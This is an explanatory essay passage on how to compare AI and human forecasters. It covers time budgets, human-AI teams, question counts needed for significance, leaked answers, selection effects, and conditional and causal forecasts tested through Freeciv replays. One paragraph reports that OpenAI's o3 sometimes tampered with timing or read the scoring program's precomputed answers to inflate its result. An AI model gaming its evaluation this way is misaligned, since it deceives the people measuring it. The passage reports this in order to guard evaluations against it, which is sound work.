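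Deciding what counts as the same budget is harder. A machine could make perhaps 2,000 forecasts for the money that a human team would need to make one. If both sides instead had the ten minutes that the machine needs per forecast, the team would barely have time to read the question. The best solution is probably to test both sides at several budgets.

METR's RE-Bench did something like this in 2024, using seven research tasks in machine learning. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. People gained much more than the agents from extra time, which a test with only one of these time limits would not have shown. This may not be true of current systems.

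Teams that don't use AI are also getting harder to find. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that even the Pros now use language models, and an ordinary search engine may put an AI-written summary at the top of the page. A strict test would therefore need locked-down computers and a list of permitted software. If superforecasters can use AI freely in ForecastBench's next human round, the comparison will no longer measure the machines' lead over people.

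### What people add to a machine

Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI system alone, even though they could always defer to it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better alone, but adding people made the results worse when AI was better alone.

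The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's AI systems existed, but some newer studies found the same problem. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, while those with their usual reference tools scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with the usual tools.

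How people and machines work together seems to matter a great deal. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues had the clinician and the AI system each make a diagnosis, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82–85%, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI system alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

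*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a matched team comparison. 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. So adding AI helped an individual at least as much as adding a human colleague. But AI never worked alone, so we can't tell what the people contributed.

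AI also helps human forecasters. "AI forecasting in 2026" cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24–28%. This experiment also did not directly test what people add to the best current forecasting systems, and their contribution has probably changed as those systems have improved.

If a machine beats a human–AI team, the reason may be that people ignored good advice, not that the machine is far ahead. Experimenters should therefore test people alone, the machine alone and the two together in the same study.

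### How many questions an experiment needs

Suppose a machine and a human team answer the same questions, and the experimenter subtracts the team's score from the machine's on each one. These differences vary a great deal from question to question, and their standard deviation is a natural unit for the machine's average advantage, d.

With n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 1/√n in these units. The usual test for statistical significance requires an average at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true edge is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed average will fall short half the time, so the experimenter needs another 0.84 to have an 80% chance of success. This gives d = 2.8/√n, or

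n = (2.8 ÷ d)².

For an edge of 0.1 standard deviations, n is 28², or 784.

| True edge (standard deviations) | Questions needed | Seasons of 99 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,136 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 1 |

Only questions that both the bots and the Pros answer count. With the 99 that Metaculus had in spring 2026, a true edge of 0.1 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about 17% of the time. Even if the Pros had answered all 297 of that season's questions, the chance would have been about 41%. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting 784 would take more than two and a half years, and by then the bots would be very different.

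The experiment needs more questions if they are related. If the questions come in groups of eight and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the experimenter needs 2.4 times as many, or about 1,900. This problem can arise with automatically generated questions, since twenty questions about share prices on the same day may all depend on one piece of news.

Whether 0.1 is the right target depends on how large a lead one expects. On events that the market puts at 50%, a forecaster at the lowest of Scott Alexander's three ceilings would beat someone who always said 50% by about 0.14 standard deviations on Metaculus' logarithmic score. Detecting that edge would take about 380 questions. At his highest ceiling, the edge would be about 0.26 standard deviations, and detecting it would take only about 115 questions. So one good season could probably reveal a very large lead, but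 not a moderate one.

In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten predicted that the trend after parity would give us a good idea within a year of whether forecasting has a ceiling near the human level, and a decisive answer within two. This seems reasonable if the bots keep improving steadily. At half a point a month, they would be six points ahead of the Pros after a year. If scores varied as they did in spring, a season of 99 questions would detect a lead of that size about 90% of the time. Scores varied much more in summer, when a six-point lead would have had only about an even chance of reaching significance.

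Supporting the shared-limit view takes more data than refuting it. The view predicts a small lead, and failing to detect a lead is only weak evidence that it is small. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for the top system on ForecastBench, which means only that the data were compatible with equal accuracy. To show that two sides are practically equal, the experimenter has to choose a margin in advance and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. If the two sides are exactly equal, an experimenter using a margin of 0.1 standard deviations and a 95% interval needs about 1,050 questions for an 80% chance of success.

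### Results that can mislead

A test is saturated when almost every answer is right, and the gap measure then depends on very few questions. If people get 98 questions out of 100 right and the machine gets 99, the machine has closed half the gap to a perfect score with one more correct answer. Harder instances and tasks with no maximum score help.

Leaked answers are a common problem when researchers test forecasting systems on past events. A model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search may return an article with the wrong date. "AI forecasting in 2026" discusses a system that scored 0.108 in such a test, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). A system that otherwise matched the median superforecaster but found leaked answers to 3% of the questions would also score about 0.108. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but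 the share of questions affected could be higher or lower because one forecast can draw on many results.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. The same synthesis cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models pretending not to know the outcome and models that didn't know it. The safest solution is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't be in the training data. Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench does this.

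A system can also cheat. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timing or looked for the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. An experimenter who saw only the score would have recorded a superhuman result. Experimenters should run the scoring program on a separate computer and have someone examine any suspiciously good result, because an AI system may find a loophole they didn't know about.

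Selecting successes distorts the evidence on forecasting as much as the evidence from published proofs. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, most of them AI systems. On market questions, 442 of them did worse than the market price they had been given. If all 527 were as good as the market and each had a 5% chance of looking significantly better, about 26 would look better by luck. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none had beaten the price, though the superforecaster median and one system from Cassi AI came close.

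Rankings based on small samples can mislead. The Metaculus Cup has only about 50 questions a season. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the people in the spring cup's top ten were in the top ten again by midsummer 2026, and the AI system that had finished third was 40th. "AI forecasting in 2026" also describes a claim that AI had beaten a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. The AI's score included a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it the AI scored 0.0999, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

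### Conditional and causal forecasts

AI systems have roughly matched experts on ordinary forecasting questions, so the most informative next tests are those that use questions with scarcer feedback. AI systems have lagged behind on one such kind, the *conditional forecast*, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual rather than sudden improvement, and that a new experiment should give a better measure within a few months.

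Conditional questions make the sample-size problem worse. If the opposition loses an election, nobody can score a forecast about what would have followed its victory. If half the conditions come true, the experimenter has to ask 1,568 questions to get 784 she can score.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a voter whether an opposition victory would make a recession more likely. That requires a *causal forecast*. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being weak on election day. The opposition wins 70% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. A recession follows 60% of the time after a weak economy and 10% of the time after a strong one, no matter who wins. The chance of a recession is then about 37% if the opposition wins and 22.5% if it loses, even though the election has no effect on it.

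The forecaster can avoid this mistake by making separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy. In each case, the chance of a recession is the same whoever wins. Real elections involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask a human team for that many forecasts, but an AI system could make them for a modest cost. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, and that no study has tested how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

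Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing, such as whether a city has a wall, and replay it many times. The difference in how often the city falls with and without the wall is the wall's true effect, which researchers can compare with human and machine forecasts.

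Replays would also make it possible to use the gap measure for forecasting, because they reveal the true probability. If the city falls in 700 of 1,000 replays, that probability is 70%, give or take about three percentage points. Suppose the human team says 60% and the machine says 66%. Their avoidable squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0016, so the machine has closed 84% of the gap. (The forecasters would need to see everything in the saved game that affects the result, or some of the error would come from missing information.)

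It isn't clear how far results from Freeciv would carry over to real politics. An AI system could practise on millions of games, which would make Freeciv a favoured task. A large lead there would therefore not count against the narrow-region view. A smaller study of real policies, with randomised trials to establish their true effects, would be slower but more convincing.

Forecasts over decades are even harder to test, because checking them normally takes decades. Astral Codex Ten's ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. Researchers could approximate this by training a model only on text from before around 1990, but they would have to find and remove every later document that had slipped in. Living experts can't forget the past few decades, so the model's forecasts would have to be compared with those people wrote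 down at the time.
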